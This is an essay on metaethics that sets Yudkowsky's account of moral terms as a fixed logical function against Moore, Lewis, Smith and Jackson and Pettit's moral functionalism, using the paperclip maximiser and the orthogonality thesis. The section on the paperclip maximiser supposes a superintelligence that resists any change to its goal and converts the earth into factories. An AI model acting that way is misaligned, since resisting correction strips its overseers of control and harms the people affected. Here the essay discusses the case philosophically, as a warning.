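# Moral judgments as fixed logical facts, and why a paperclip maximiser would not share them

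## The question, and the terms needed to state it

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out one metaethical position in a series of essays in 2008 and restated it in 2012. He holds that words such as "right" and "should" refer to one fixed function that ranks possible actions and outcomes, and that moral judgments are true or false in roughly the way arithmetical statements are. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and David Lewis had already defended closely related positions.

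Suppose a person and a machine are looking at a hospital. The machine, usually nicknamed Clippy, is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent of great ability whose only final goal (what it pursues for its own sake) is for there to be more paperclips. The two have pooled everything they know. They agree on how many patients are in the wards, which of them will die if the ventilators stop, and how much pain that will involve. They also agree that the building and its equipment contain a thousand tonnes of steel, enough for a billion paperclips at a gram each. The person still wants to keep the hospital running, while Clippy wants to melt it down.

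Is either of them mistaken, and if so, about what? Another survey of the building would not answer this, since neither disputes the first.

### What Clippy might have missed

Non-naturalists think that melting down the hospital is wrong, that this is a fact beyond any the natural sciences could list, and that Clippy has missed it. Naturalists think wrongness is itself a natural feature of the act, perhaps the happiness it destroys, so Clippy already knows the fact, though possibly not under the name "wrong". Expressivists think that someone who calls the act wrong is expressing an attitude to it, not describing it, so there is no fact for Clippy to miss. Relativists think moral judgments are true or false only relative to some person or group, so the person's verdict could be true by human standards and false by others. Error theorists think the person is mistaken, because moral judgments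 aim at truth but nothing in the world makes them true.

Each answer has a well-known problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* lists two for non-naturalism, which has to explain how moral properties fit in with natural ones and how anybody finds out about them. Naturalism avoids both, but calling something good seems to say more than that it has certain natural features. Expressivism has trouble with the grammar of moral sentences. In the crude version that the philosopher A. J. Ayer defended in 1936, "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. It is hard to see how an exclamation could be a premise in an argument, as moral sentences plainly can. More recent expressivists, who call their project quasi-realism, try to justify talking about moral truth. They treat "it is true that lying is wrong" as another way of expressing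 the attitude that "lying is wrong" expresses. A quasi-realist can therefore sincerely say that Clippy is mistaken.

Kant's answer doesn't fit neatly under any one item on this list. He thought the concept of a rational agent was enough to ground moral demands on every such agent, including the demand never to treat anyone solely as a means. If he was right, Clippy's failure to meet those demands is a failure of reason, however well it plans.

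All of these positions except expressivism are forms of cognitivism, the thesis that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false. Yudkowsky is a cognitivist, but whether he is a moral realist depends on how the term is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) says realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many authors require more. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, adds that people cannot make an act right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is, and that even careful and honest thought may reach the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* likewise reserves the word "realism" for the stronger thesis that moral facts are objective, meaning that they do not depend on what anyone thinks, in the way that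 a diamond's being carbon does not but its being worth a thousand dollars does.

Yudkowsky is a realist in the weak sense, and in 2012 he denied that his view was a form of anti-realism. In an online discussion with the philosopher David Pearce, however, he called himself a cognitivist and not a realist. There he used "realism" to mean the belief that some facts would compel any mind that knew them, and he thinks there are no such facts. The two remarks are compatible, because whether his view counts as realism depends on the definition.

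### Functions, truth-conditions and logical facts

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. Multiplication is a function: give it 2 and 3, and it returns 6. The moral function, on Yudkowsky's view, takes actions or outcomes as its inputs and returns their places in a ranking. Call it *M*. Another function, *C*, takes an outcome and returns the number of paperclips in it. For the hospital, on the view under discussion,

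*M*(keep it) > *M*(melt it down), and

*C*(melt it down) − *C*(keep it) = 1,000,000,000.

Both lines can be true at once. The person and Clippy can agree on both if each can work out both functions, but each acts on a different function.

The truth-condition of a statement is what has to be the case for it to be true. "The hospital has forty beds" is true if there are forty beds in it, which one can check by counting. Yudkowsky proposes that "it would be better to keep the hospital than to melt it down" is true if *M* ranks keeping it above melting it down. On this proposal, the statement's truth does not depend on *C* or on anyone's opinion of *M*.

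What sort of fact is it that *M* ranks one thing above another? A physical fact concerns what exists at some place and time, while a logical fact, as people use the phrase in this debate, concerns an abstract structure. This usage is loose, since a logician would call most of the examples mathematical. Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012) illustrates the distinction with a table that holds a heap of two apples and a heap of three. The product of the two numbers is 6, yet someone who ground up the table, or the whole universe, would find no 6 in the powder. He thinks that rightness is absent from the powder in the same way, and that this should trouble nobody. His argument for classing moral truths as logical goes well beyond the analogy, which by itself shows only that a statement can be true without naming an object in the world.

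A verdict on a real hospital still needs physical facts, because they are the function's inputs. *By Which It May Be Judged* sorts disputes about what is fair into three kinds. People may have false beliefs about the world, such as that the wards are empty. They may have the facts right but make a mistake working out the answer, as in long division. Or they may attach the same word to different functions, in which case, Yudkowsky says, they do not disagree about any common subject and simply want different things. The person and Clippy do not disagree in either of the first two ways. Whether the third kind is a disagreement at all is one of the points on which critics challenge Yudkowsky most strongly.

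The picture also bears on an old puzzle. If two hospitals are alike in every non-moral respect, including their patients' histories and the consequences of losing each building, it seems impossible that melting down one should be wrong and melting down the other fine. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that there can be no difference of one kind without a difference of another kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general idea with a painting and a perfect forgery. If the two are alike in every microphysical detail, they must also be alike in the arrangement of colours on the canvas. The encyclopedia's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the moral version, that no two actions or states of affairs can differ ethically without some natural difference between them. The name for such theses goes back to R. M. Hare in 1952.

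Väyrynen (2016) points out that supervenience is a necessary connection and so needs explaining, and that a theory which cannot explain it is to that extent worse than its rivals. Critics make this objection to non-naturalists in particular, who hold that wrongness is something over and above the natural facts and so must explain why it can never vary unless those facts do. Supervenience is easy to explain if moral judgments are given by a function, since a function cannot return two outputs for one input. As long as the inputs are non-moral descriptions, two hospitals with the same description must get the same verdict. This is only a modest point in the view's favour, because a naturalist who identifies wrongness with lost happiness can explain supervenience just as easily.

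### The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to warn readers against assuming that artificial minds would have humanlike motives. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers create such a machine by making a mistake in its goal system, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

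It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip maximiser. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip Maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, credits him with the first mention, on a mailing list called Extropians. He did write about machines devoted to making endless paperclips in a message from March 2003, but Bostrom may already have been writing his paper by then. The two men also drew different lessons from the example. In Bostrom's version, people accidentally give a machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine that internally develops a different goal from the one its makers gave it. The later name reflects this, and refers to tiny squiggles of molecules shaped like paperclips. How Clippy got its goal makes no difference for metaethics.

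It matters that the goal is final. In a mailing-list discussion of ethics with Yudkowsky (2004), Keith Henson suggested that a machine that began to think about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, then branch out into report covers, and finally give up on fastening papers and make magnetic media. That could well happen to an agent that wanted its papers kept together, but Clippy has no interest in papers. Anything it learns about stationery can change how it makes paperclips, but gives it no reason to want something else.

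Bostrom later turned the example into a general claim. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He allows for marginal exceptions, since a very simple mind may have no room for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

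David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis. If Hume is right, no number of true beliefs about hospitals will make Clippy spare one. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, an agent might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could plan his week flawlessly either way.

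The thesis therefore concerns only which agents are possible, not whether any of them act wrongly or what "wrongly" means. A non-naturalist can accept it. So can a Kantian, who will say that Clippy is intelligent in Bostrom's sense but defective in reason. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom even allows that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that moral questions have answers we can reach by reasoning. He still thought it was up to the designers to give it good motives.

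This conflicts with a thesis about moral psychology called motivational internalism. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* gives a simple version: necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it. The thesis is somewhat intuitive. If someone said he ought to visit his mother but showed no inclination to go, most people would doubt that he meant it. The standard difficulty is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is utterly indifferent to them.

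Clippy is an amoralist only if it makes moral judgments. An internalist can say that it does not, because judging an act wrong requires caring, and Clippy doesn't care even if it can predict which acts people will call wrong and perhaps compute *M* exactly. Someone who rejects internalism can say that Clippy judges correctly but is not moved by its judgments. The danger to the hospital is the same on either account.

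### Three claims that can come apart

Yudkowsky's view combines three claims, and it helps to keep them separate.

1. A semantic claim: "right" and "should" refer to one fixed function over actions and outcomes, the same function whatever anyone happens to think of its verdicts.
2. A metaphysical claim: that function is a logical entity, and no rearrangement of the physical world would change how it ranks a given outcome.
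3. A claim about agents: an agent of any ability may fail to act on that function, and need not have made any mistake of fact or logic in its own reasoning.

Many error theorists and expressivists would accept the claim about agents and reject the rest, and they would see Clippy as support for their own positions. A naturalist might accept that "right" refers to something fixed and hold that it is a property found in the physical world. A Kantian could agree that moral truths are abstract and fixed, but insist that an agent which ignores them is reasoning badly.

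In its reply to Yudkowsky, the blog Rationally Speaking (2013) accepts that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic, but denies that morality is logic "all the way down". On this account, the axioms come from human nature. Morality makes sense, as Aristotle thought, for beings of a certain kind with certain needs, and it is a contingent fact that such beings exist.

Yudkowsky could grant most of this. Evolution may well explain why people care about *M* and not *C*, just as it may explain why they can count, but the answers to sums don't depend on evolution. The two accounts differ on what would have been right if human nature had been different. If human nature supplies the axioms, other things would presumably have been right for people with that different nature. If "right", as we use it, refers to *M* regardless of human nature, the same things would still have been right, and those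 people would have cared about something else, perhaps using the same word for it.

That answer depends heavily on the semantic claim. Nobody has ever written *M* down, and countless functions match it on hospitals but differ from it elsewhere. If the word "right" refers to exactly one function, something about the people who use the word must determine which one.

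## Earlier analyses that fix what moral words refer to, 1903–1998

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no definition could capture what "good" refers to. He thought the leading moral theories of his day all made the mistake of treating a natural property that good things often have as goodness itself. For most of the twentieth century, philosophers who wanted to explain what "good" refers to had to begin with Moore's argument.

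### Moore's open question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly this argument against the proposal that to be good is to be pleasant.

1. Suppose someone understands both words and grants that a certain afternoon was pleasant.
2. She can still ask whether it was good, and asking does not show that she is muddled about either word.
3. She could not sensibly ask whether the pleasant afternoon was pleasant.
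4. So thinking that something is pleasant is different from thinking that it is good.
5. So pleasantness and goodness are different properties.

Moore thought that for any natural property N, such as being pleasant, "this is N, but is it good?" would remain an open question. He allowed that everything pleasant might turn out to be good, but denied that anyone could establish this by thinking about what the words mean. He concluded that goodness is a simple, non-natural property that nobody can define.

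Most philosophers of the time found the argument decisive. Some followed Moore and defended moral knowledge by comparing it with knowledge of mathematics, which does not come through the senses either. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison, but without the non-natural properties they were defending. Others became expressivists and said that the question stays open because granting that the afternoon was pleasant is not yet taking a stand in its favour.

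Philosophers who still hoped for a naturalistic account attacked the last two steps. Water is a counterexample to the assumption in step 5 that two ways of thinking must be about two properties. People used the word "water" competently for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Any of those people, told what H₂O was, could have sensibly asked "this is H₂O, but is it water?", even though H₂O is water.

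The bolder reply, to step 4, is that a definition can correctly analyse what a word means without being obvious to people who know the word. Mathematicians worked with continuous functions for well over a century before anyone gave the definition now in the textbooks, and a student who understands well what a continuous curve is may doubt at first that the definition captures it. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, use the example of money. Nobody thinks money is a basic ingredient of the world, so there must be some true statement of the form "X is money if and only if X is …" that does not use the word "money" again. Someone can spend money all his life without being able to complete that statement, and Jackson and Pettit add that writing it down may not be easy.

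This shows that an open question does not rule out a definition, but it gives no reason to think "good" has one. Moore's defenders can also point out that students who work with the textbook definition of continuity for long enough usually stop doubting it, while no definition of "good" has yet had that effect on most people who have studied it.

### Good as what we would favour

One family of definitions starts from how people respond to things. Its general form is:

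x is good if and only if S would take attitude A towards x in conditions C.

The schema resembles a familiar account of colour, in which a thing is red if it would look red to normal people in daylight. People can be wrong about colours because they are often in bad light, and under the schema they can also be wrong about what is good. Theories differ in how they fill in S, A and C.

Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) defines an act as right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This imagined observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all vividly, has no stake in the matter and no favourites, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth called the theory absolutist because the definition does not mention the speaker, so "that was right" has the same truth-condition whoever says it. However, these qualities do not guarantee that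 any two ideal observers would react alike.

The philosopher David Lewis replaced the observer with "us". In a paper from a 1989 symposium, later reprinted as Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He recognised that this was only a schema until he specified what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

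*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) sets out Lewis's answers. To value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't desires the cigarette without valuing it. The ideal condition is a kind of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person fully pictures what it would be like for the thing to be so. "We" covers everyone who shares the relevant dispositions. If hardly anyone shares them, a person who talks about what is valuable may be speaking only for himself.

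Moore had already attacked a view very close to Lewis's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of the two views he singled out was that to be good is to be the object of a desire that one desires to have. Lewis added the ideal conditions, so people can be wrong about what is good. He called his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denied that it made all our opinions about value correct. He also thought it an advantage that the theory was internalist. If the good is what we would want to want, we would expect people who recognise it to usually feel some pull towards it.

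Michael Smith, another of the speakers in Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, arrived at a similar schema through a puzzle about three claims. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, someone who judges an act right seems necessarily to have some motive for doing it, and motives consist partly of desires. These claims are hard to hold together because believing that something is the case is distinct from wanting to do something about it. Expressivists reject the first claim. Others reject the second, saying that a moral upbringing merely tends to instil the beliefs and the desires together.

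Smith wanted to keep all three, so he took the belief that an act is right to be a belief about what one would desire if one deliberated well. A person who has this belief but feels no motive to act on it is to that extent irrational, like someone who wants an end but is indifferent to the only means. For Smith, deliberating well includes following principles that lead from facts about one's circumstances to conclusions about what is desirable. His example is a principle of limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain by doing a certain thing, then doing it is desirable, other things being equal.

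If that principle is a principle of reason, then the paperclip maximiser, which knows the patients are in pain and has no wish to relieve it, is reasoning badly. Smith did not claim to have shown that there are any such principles. If there are none, he said, then every judgment that some act is right is strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of what rightness is. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he wrote that moral facts exist only if all fully rational agents would converge in what they wanted done. On that definition, if a fully rational paperclip maximiser were even possible, there would be no moral facts.

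Lewis rejected this approach, saying that it would not help to "juggle terms" by classing the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. Smith quotes this remark in order to reject it. In reply to a related complaint, he says that even someone who says 7 and 5 make 12 ultimately relies on a disposition that he must simply take for granted, and nobody thinks arithmetic arbitrary on that account. So a principle does not have to persuade every possible mind to be sound. Lewis and Smith disagreed about whether limited altruism has the same standing as addition.

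### If we had been different

Dispositional theories hold that the good is what people would value in ideal conditions. Suppose human beings had evolved so that even the fullest imaginative acquaintance with torture made them want to want more of it. On these theories, torture would then have been good. Hardly anyone accepts this. It is more natural to say that those people would have been horribly mistaken, or at least that torture would still have been horrible. Lewis denied that his theory quite implied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that it came "too close for comfort".

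The usual repair is to rigidify the definition. A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation one describes, whatever people in that situation use the word for. "The author of *Hamlet*" is not rigid: if Marlowe had written the play, the author of *Hamlet* would have been Marlowe. "Shakespeare" is rigid, and adding the word "actual" makes the description rigid too. So the repaired definition of value has the word "actually" in it:

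x is good in any situation if and only if we, with the dispositions we actually have, would value x in ideal conditions.

On the first definition, torture in the other history is good, because the people there are disposed to favour it. On the second, it is bad, because only our dispositions count, even when we are talking about a history in which nobody shares them. If we had been different, we would have cared about different things and perhaps used the word "good" for something else, but what is good would have been the same.

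The repair does not change the verdict on torture in the actual world, since both definitions use the dispositions we have there. The people of the other history can rigidify too. Their word "good", defined in the same way, refers to what they are disposed to favour, so when one of them says "torture is good, and it would have been good even if we had all been squeamish", that is true in his language.

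Lewis thought the repair made the worry harder to state but did not remove it. People disposed to value petty sleaze could have used the word "value" by the same rule we use, and would then have been right to call petty sleaze a value.

Smith illustrated a related complaint with the siege of Leningrad. The citizens loved their city and fought for it because they had grown up there. If they had grown up in Berlin, they would have loved Berlin, so it would have been absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for not loving Leningrad. Smith thought that if caring about justice were like this, disapproving of people who care only for themselves would be just as absurd. He argued that it does not help for me to say that I dislike even those possible versions of myself who have no interest in justice, because one of those versions would dislike me for not being entirely selfish.

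This objection has some force, but against a different claim. Smith's example shows that we might have cared about other things, and that we cannot appeal to our caring to show that others ought to share it. A defender of the rigidified definition can accept both points and still deny that torture would have been good. Nothing about Leningrad or Berlin shows that it would have been.

### Moral functionalism

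Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit use the whole body of ordinary moral belief, rather than one disposition, to determine what "good" refers to. They developed this view, moral functionalism, in papers of the 1990s and in Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). They took the idea from the philosophy of mind. On one view of mental words, "pain" means whatever inner state injury typically causes and that typically leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop. Jackson and Pettit argue that moral words similarly get their meanings from their places in a network of common beliefs, which they call folk morality.

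Jackson and Pettit sort these beliefs into clauses of three types. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal-role clauses connect moral terms with each other. For example, many people find it plausible that someone ought to take the best option open to her, though others say only that taking it is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, someone who comes to believe she ought to stop eating meat will tend to become a vegetarian.

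Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is how people argue about moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that we should always do what produces the most happiness, object that it would sometimes tell us to punish an innocent person, that it makes the best act compulsory however great the sacrifice for the agent, and that nobody could live with the impartial motives it calls for. These objections appeal to an input clause, an internal-role clause and an output clause respectively. Utilitarians try to explain away the apparent clashes with these clauses. If they succeeded in every case, Jackson and Pettit say, utilitarianism would have won and there would be nothing left to argue about. They think the best explanation of why people argue this way is that fitting the clauses is what makes a moral theory true.

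The argument describes much moral philosophy well, but it is weaker as evidence about meaning, because a Moorean would expect the same behaviour. If our considered moral beliefs are our best evidence about a non-natural property, a theory that fits them all will seem correct to a Moorean too.

### The definition, and a toy version of it

So far the account looks circular, since it explains "right" by means of beliefs that use the words "right", "wrong" and "good". Jackson and Pettit avoid the circle with a technique that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and that Rudolf Carnap and Lewis developed for the vocabulary of scientific theories. Write folk morality out as one long sentence, T(M₁, …, Mₙ), in which M₁ to Mₙ are all the moral terms. Take out each moral term and put a variable in its place. Then say that there are properties which make the result true:

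there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ).

This is the Ramsey sentence of folk morality, and it contains no moral words. If xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness", the definition of "right" is:

y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ).

In plain words, to be right is to have the property that fills the "rightness" place in folk morality.

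The real T would be enormous, but a toy version with two moral terms and three clauses shows how the method works. Let "right" mean only "permissible", and let T be:

(a) torturing someone for fun is wrong;

(b) an act is right if and only if it is not wrong;

(c) people tend to avoid doing what they believe to be wrong.

Replacing rightness with x₁ and wrongness with x₂ gives the Ramsey sentence "There are properties x₁ and x₂ such that torturing someone for fun has x₂, an act has x₁ if and only if it lacks x₂, and people tend to avoid doing what they believe has x₂." An act is right if it has the x₁ of some pair that meets these conditions, and wrong if it has the x₂.

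All three clauses are more or less true if x₂ is causing pain to someone else and x₁ is not causing it. The same is true if x₂ is being illegal and x₁ is being legal. When a dentist drills a tooth, it hurts, so it is wrong on the first pair, but it is legal, so it is right on the second. The definition as it stands therefore makes the drilling both right and wrong, which clause (b) forbids.

Lewis's 1970 version of the method guarded against this by requiring that exactly one set of properties fit. Jackson and Pettit give their formula only in outline and leave that requirement out. Either way, adding more clauses solves the problem. A clause saying that drilling a bad tooth with the patient's consent is right excludes the property of causing pain. Another, saying that it is wrong to hand a refugee over to her persecutors even where the law demands it, excludes illegality. With enough such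 clauses, whatever still fits will be a complicated property that people can often recognise without being able to describe it. This may explain how people could be talking about one particular moral function although nobody has ever written it down.

The opposite problem is that no property may fit. Someone might insist on a much stronger version of (c), on which believing that an act is wrong guarantees a desire not to do it, and then argue that no property meets this condition. The Ramsey sentence would then be false, and nothing would be right or wrong. This is how an error theorist can accept moral functionalism. Jackson and Pettit would rather weaken the clause. People once took "atom" to mean, in part, something that could not be split. When physicists split atoms, it was sensible to drop that condition rather than conclude that atoms didn't exist. Jackson and Pettit also find it hard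 to believe that moral words would have been so useful for settling conflicts of interest if they applied to nothing.

The definition also explains why moral facts supervene on non-moral facts. Only non-moral words appear after "if and only if", so anyone who knew all the non-moral facts could in principle work out the moral ones from the meanings of the words.

A further argument in Jackson's book starts from supervenience itself. We could list every possible way an act could be, in non-moral terms, and mark the ways on which it is right. The list may be infinite, but "is one of the marked ways" is a non-moral description, and it applies to all and only the right acts in every possible situation. Jackson held that two predicates that apply to the same things in every possible situation stand for the same property. Rightness is therefore a property that non-moral language can describe, contrary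 to Moore. The doubtful step is the claim that such predicates stand for the same property. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, yet many philosophers think these are two different properties. Jackson replied that they are two ways of thinking about a single property, the same distinction that naturalists use against Moore's step 5.

### Telling "right" from "wrong"

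In *The Moral Problem*, Smith raised what philosophers now call the permutation problem for definitions of this sort. He began with colours. Everyone knows that orange is more similar to red than to green, that red things look red to normal people in good light, and so on. If we replace all the colour words with variables, much of what remains is a pattern of similarities. That pattern may fit the colours just as well when we shuffle them, and then the definition of "red" will not distinguish red from some other colour. Smith thought moral terms might have the same problem.

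This would happen in the toy theory if we kept only (b), which says that an act is right if and only if it is not wrong. That is equivalent to saying that an act is wrong if and only if it is not right, so any pair of properties that fits the theory also fits it in the opposite order. The definitions of "right" and "wrong" therefore come out the same and, worse, every act satisfies both.

Functionalists can reply by restoring the other clauses. The words "torturing someone for fun" in (a) are not moral terms, so no variable replaces them. If the two properties were swapped, torture would have to lack the property of causing pain, but torture does cause pain. The output clause helps in the same way, because avoiding an act is behaviour that can be described without moral words. So the objection succeeds against a purely structural definition, which explains moral terms only by their relations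 to one another, but Jackson and Pettit's definition is not purely structural.

But the reply depends heavily on the input clauses, and many people doubt that these clauses are part of what moral words mean. Two people who argue about whether it is always wrong to kill except in self-defence seem to mean the same thing by "wrong". If the answer were part of the word's meaning, it seems that at least one of them would have to mean something else by it.

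Jackson and Pettit grant that this line of thought is appealing, but they answer that what people mean by a word always depends on the judgments they use it to make, and they ask what else could fix the meaning of "wrong". An intention to use the word as other people do is not enough. A person can have that intention and fail, and if everyone had only that intention, the word would have no meaning. An English speaker and a Croatian speaker can also disagree about whether an act is morally good without either having any intentions about the other's words.

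### Mature folk morality

Present-day folk morality could not fix what moral words refer to. Parts of it contradict each other, as people's quick answers to slightly different versions of the same dilemma often show, and some of it expresses attitudes that we would be right to give up. Jackson therefore defined moral terms by their roles in mature folk morality, the theory that people would reach if they faced these problems and kept arguing. "Right" refers to whatever property fills the rightness role in that theory.

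On this account, the two people who disagree about killing can still mean the same thing by "wrong", because its meaning is fixed by the theory they would both reach rather than by their present opinions. Until they reach that theory, either of them may be mistaken. A whole society could also be mistaken, which a definition based on its current opinions would not allow.

All this depends on people reaching the same mature theory. Jackson and Pettit give modest evidence that they will, arguing that people who write books and give talks on ethics must think they have some chance of persuading others. This shows that philosophers hope to succeed, but it is little evidence that they will, and Jackson and Pettit allow that the hope may be vain. In that case several mature theories would give moral words somewhat different meanings, and some moral disagreements would be merely verbal. Jackson and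 Pettit regard this as a real drawback, though not one peculiar to their theory, since an expressivist or a Moorean also has to find out whether other people mean what he means.

Even complete agreement among human beings would not settle what happens if another people's moral beliefs mature into a different theory. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment Moral Twin Earth is based on this possibility. The definition of "right" contains no moral words, but no one can yet write it out in full because it depends on an unfinished theory.

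## Morality as a fixed question: Yudkowsky's account of 2008

Jackson and Pettit started from shared beliefs about right and wrong and asked which properties fit them. Yudkowsky instead proposed to ask first how a brain comes to label things "right". He did so in *The Meaning of Right*, which he published on the blog Overcoming Bias in late July 2008, at the end of a long series of posts. He granted that this is a question for cognitive science and has no moral content of its own, but he thought the answer would make it easier to see what people are asking when they ask what is right.

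### Where the "should" label comes from

Yudkowsky's usual example is a child on a railway track with a train approaching. A switch would stop the train, a string would flip the switch, and a button would pull the string. If someone should save the child, then, other things being equal, she should flip the switch, and therefore pull the string, and therefore press the button. Value seems to pass backward from effects to causes. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of moralities of duty as well, since anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button. It never occurred to him to doubt that value passes backward in this way, even in the years when he was trying to doubt every moral belief he had, including that human life has value.

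A simple planning program works in the same way. Suppose we build a machine to save children and give it a model of the track. It searches forward from its available actions and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from the situations in which the child lives, and labels each situation that leads to one of them "leads-to-child-living". When the two searches meet, the machine has found a sequence of actions that ends with the child alive, and it carries out that sequence. The program would run just as well if the label were a string of nonsense. Yudkowsky claims that the human sense of "should" is what running a decision procedure of this general kind feels like.

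The moral philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that "should" does not always pass backward. If the only way to press the button were to shoot a bystander so that he fell on it, Ord thought the whole rescue would be impermissible. We therefore have to judge everything that saving the child involves before we can conclude that we should save her. Yudkowsky replied that wrongness passes backward from the shooting, just as rightness passes backward from the button, and that here the wrongness is greater. Ord answered that rightness and wrongness can't be added up. Goodness and badness can, but then the planner might as well total the good and bad along each path and choose the best.

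Ord gives the better account of how to decide. Yudkowsky even lent it some support by allowing that certain values, such as people being in control of their own lives, may make sense only over a stretch of time. But Yudkowsky's main claim still holds, because it requires only that a computation mark some actions and not others, and a program that totals up whole paths also does that.

### Seventeen objects

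People also reason about rightness as if it were an observable feature of things. Someone who was glad to have a waterskin on three long hunts concludes that taking one on long hunts is a good idea. Yudkowsky suggests that this saves effort, because the brain can reuse abilities that evolved for questions like whether brightly coloured animals are poisonous. But people may then mistake goodness for something physically attached to acts. This is an example of what he calls the mind projection fallacy, in which people treat features of their own minds as features of the world.

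To show that the mistake is avoidable, he imagines people whose brains automatically label any group of objects with its remainder on division by five. Seventeen is three fives and two over, so to these people a group of seventeen stones looks the same in one respect as a group of two. They may not be able to count, but they have five words for the five ways a group can look. They would be wrong to decide that this quality was an extra physical attribute, like electric charge. Yet if one of them says that the seventeen stones have the look we would call "remainder 2", her statement is true, and "remainder 3" would be false. They can also discover regularities, for instance that any group that leaves seven over on division by ten leaves two over on division by five.

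Yudkowsky concludes that a property can have a truth-condition as long as there is a well-defined way to compute it, even if nobody who uses the word can say what the computation is. The example establishes this, but not that rightness is well defined. Division also differs from rightness in that anyone who learns to divide can check the remainder and will get the same answer as everybody else.

Yudkowsky uses the child-saving machine to separate two parts of a judgment about what to do. Suppose the machine could save the child by jumping in the air. It is an empirical fact that the jump would work, and a logical fact that a procedure for tracing back from the child's survival, applied to a world like that, labels the jump. Now suppose stomping its left foot would also save the child, and the machine stomps instead. Both facts about the jump still hold, even though no jump ever takes place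 and nobody could discover them by looking for jumps followed by rescues.

Yudkowsky expected some readers to despair on learning that no physical tag marks what they should do. He thought they were confusing the absence of a tag with a tag marked zero. If there are no tags, then no tag marks the child's life as worthless either.

### What the word stands for in a human being

For the machine, "should" stands for one simple thing, but Yudkowsky says a human being's "should" stands for an enormous question. It includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been served, and a great many other concerns. Everybody uses this question all day long, but nobody can write the whole of it down, just as nobody can print out a list of the neurons in their own brain.

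The question includes both a person's present goals and the arguments that would change her mind if she heard them. Her present values are therefore an approximation to the ones she would have after hearing all those arguments, insofar as there is a coherent answer to what those would be. The account thus allows for moral error, since people who thought they should enslave their defeated enemies were mistaken, on this account, if arguments they had never heard would have persuaded them otherwise.

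Someone might doubt that there is any such question in her head. Yudkowsky answers with an argument he wishes he could have put to his younger self. If he had known nothing about morality, the rule "do whatever Emperor Ming says" would have seemed as good a guide as any other. He would have rejected that rule, so he must have known something about what morality is. Without some such knowledge, Yudkowsky thinks, nothing would distinguish the question "What is right?" from "What is wrong?" Jackson and Pettit's input clauses distinguished those two words in the same way. The argument shows that even a thorough sceptic has moral standards, but it doesn't settle whether those standards amount to one definite function.

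Yudkowsky then asks what the function takes as its input. We can treat "sexy" as a function of both an admirer and the person admired, so that the answer varies with the admirer. Or we can fix one admirer's taste and treat the word as a function of the person admired alone. He treats "right" in the second way. Suppose someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. A function that took in a person and an act, and applied that person's standards, would now return the verdict that killing is fine. The function he means by "right" takes in only the situation, and its output depends on whether anyone gets killed, so the pill doesn't change its verdict. If he then killed people, he says, something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

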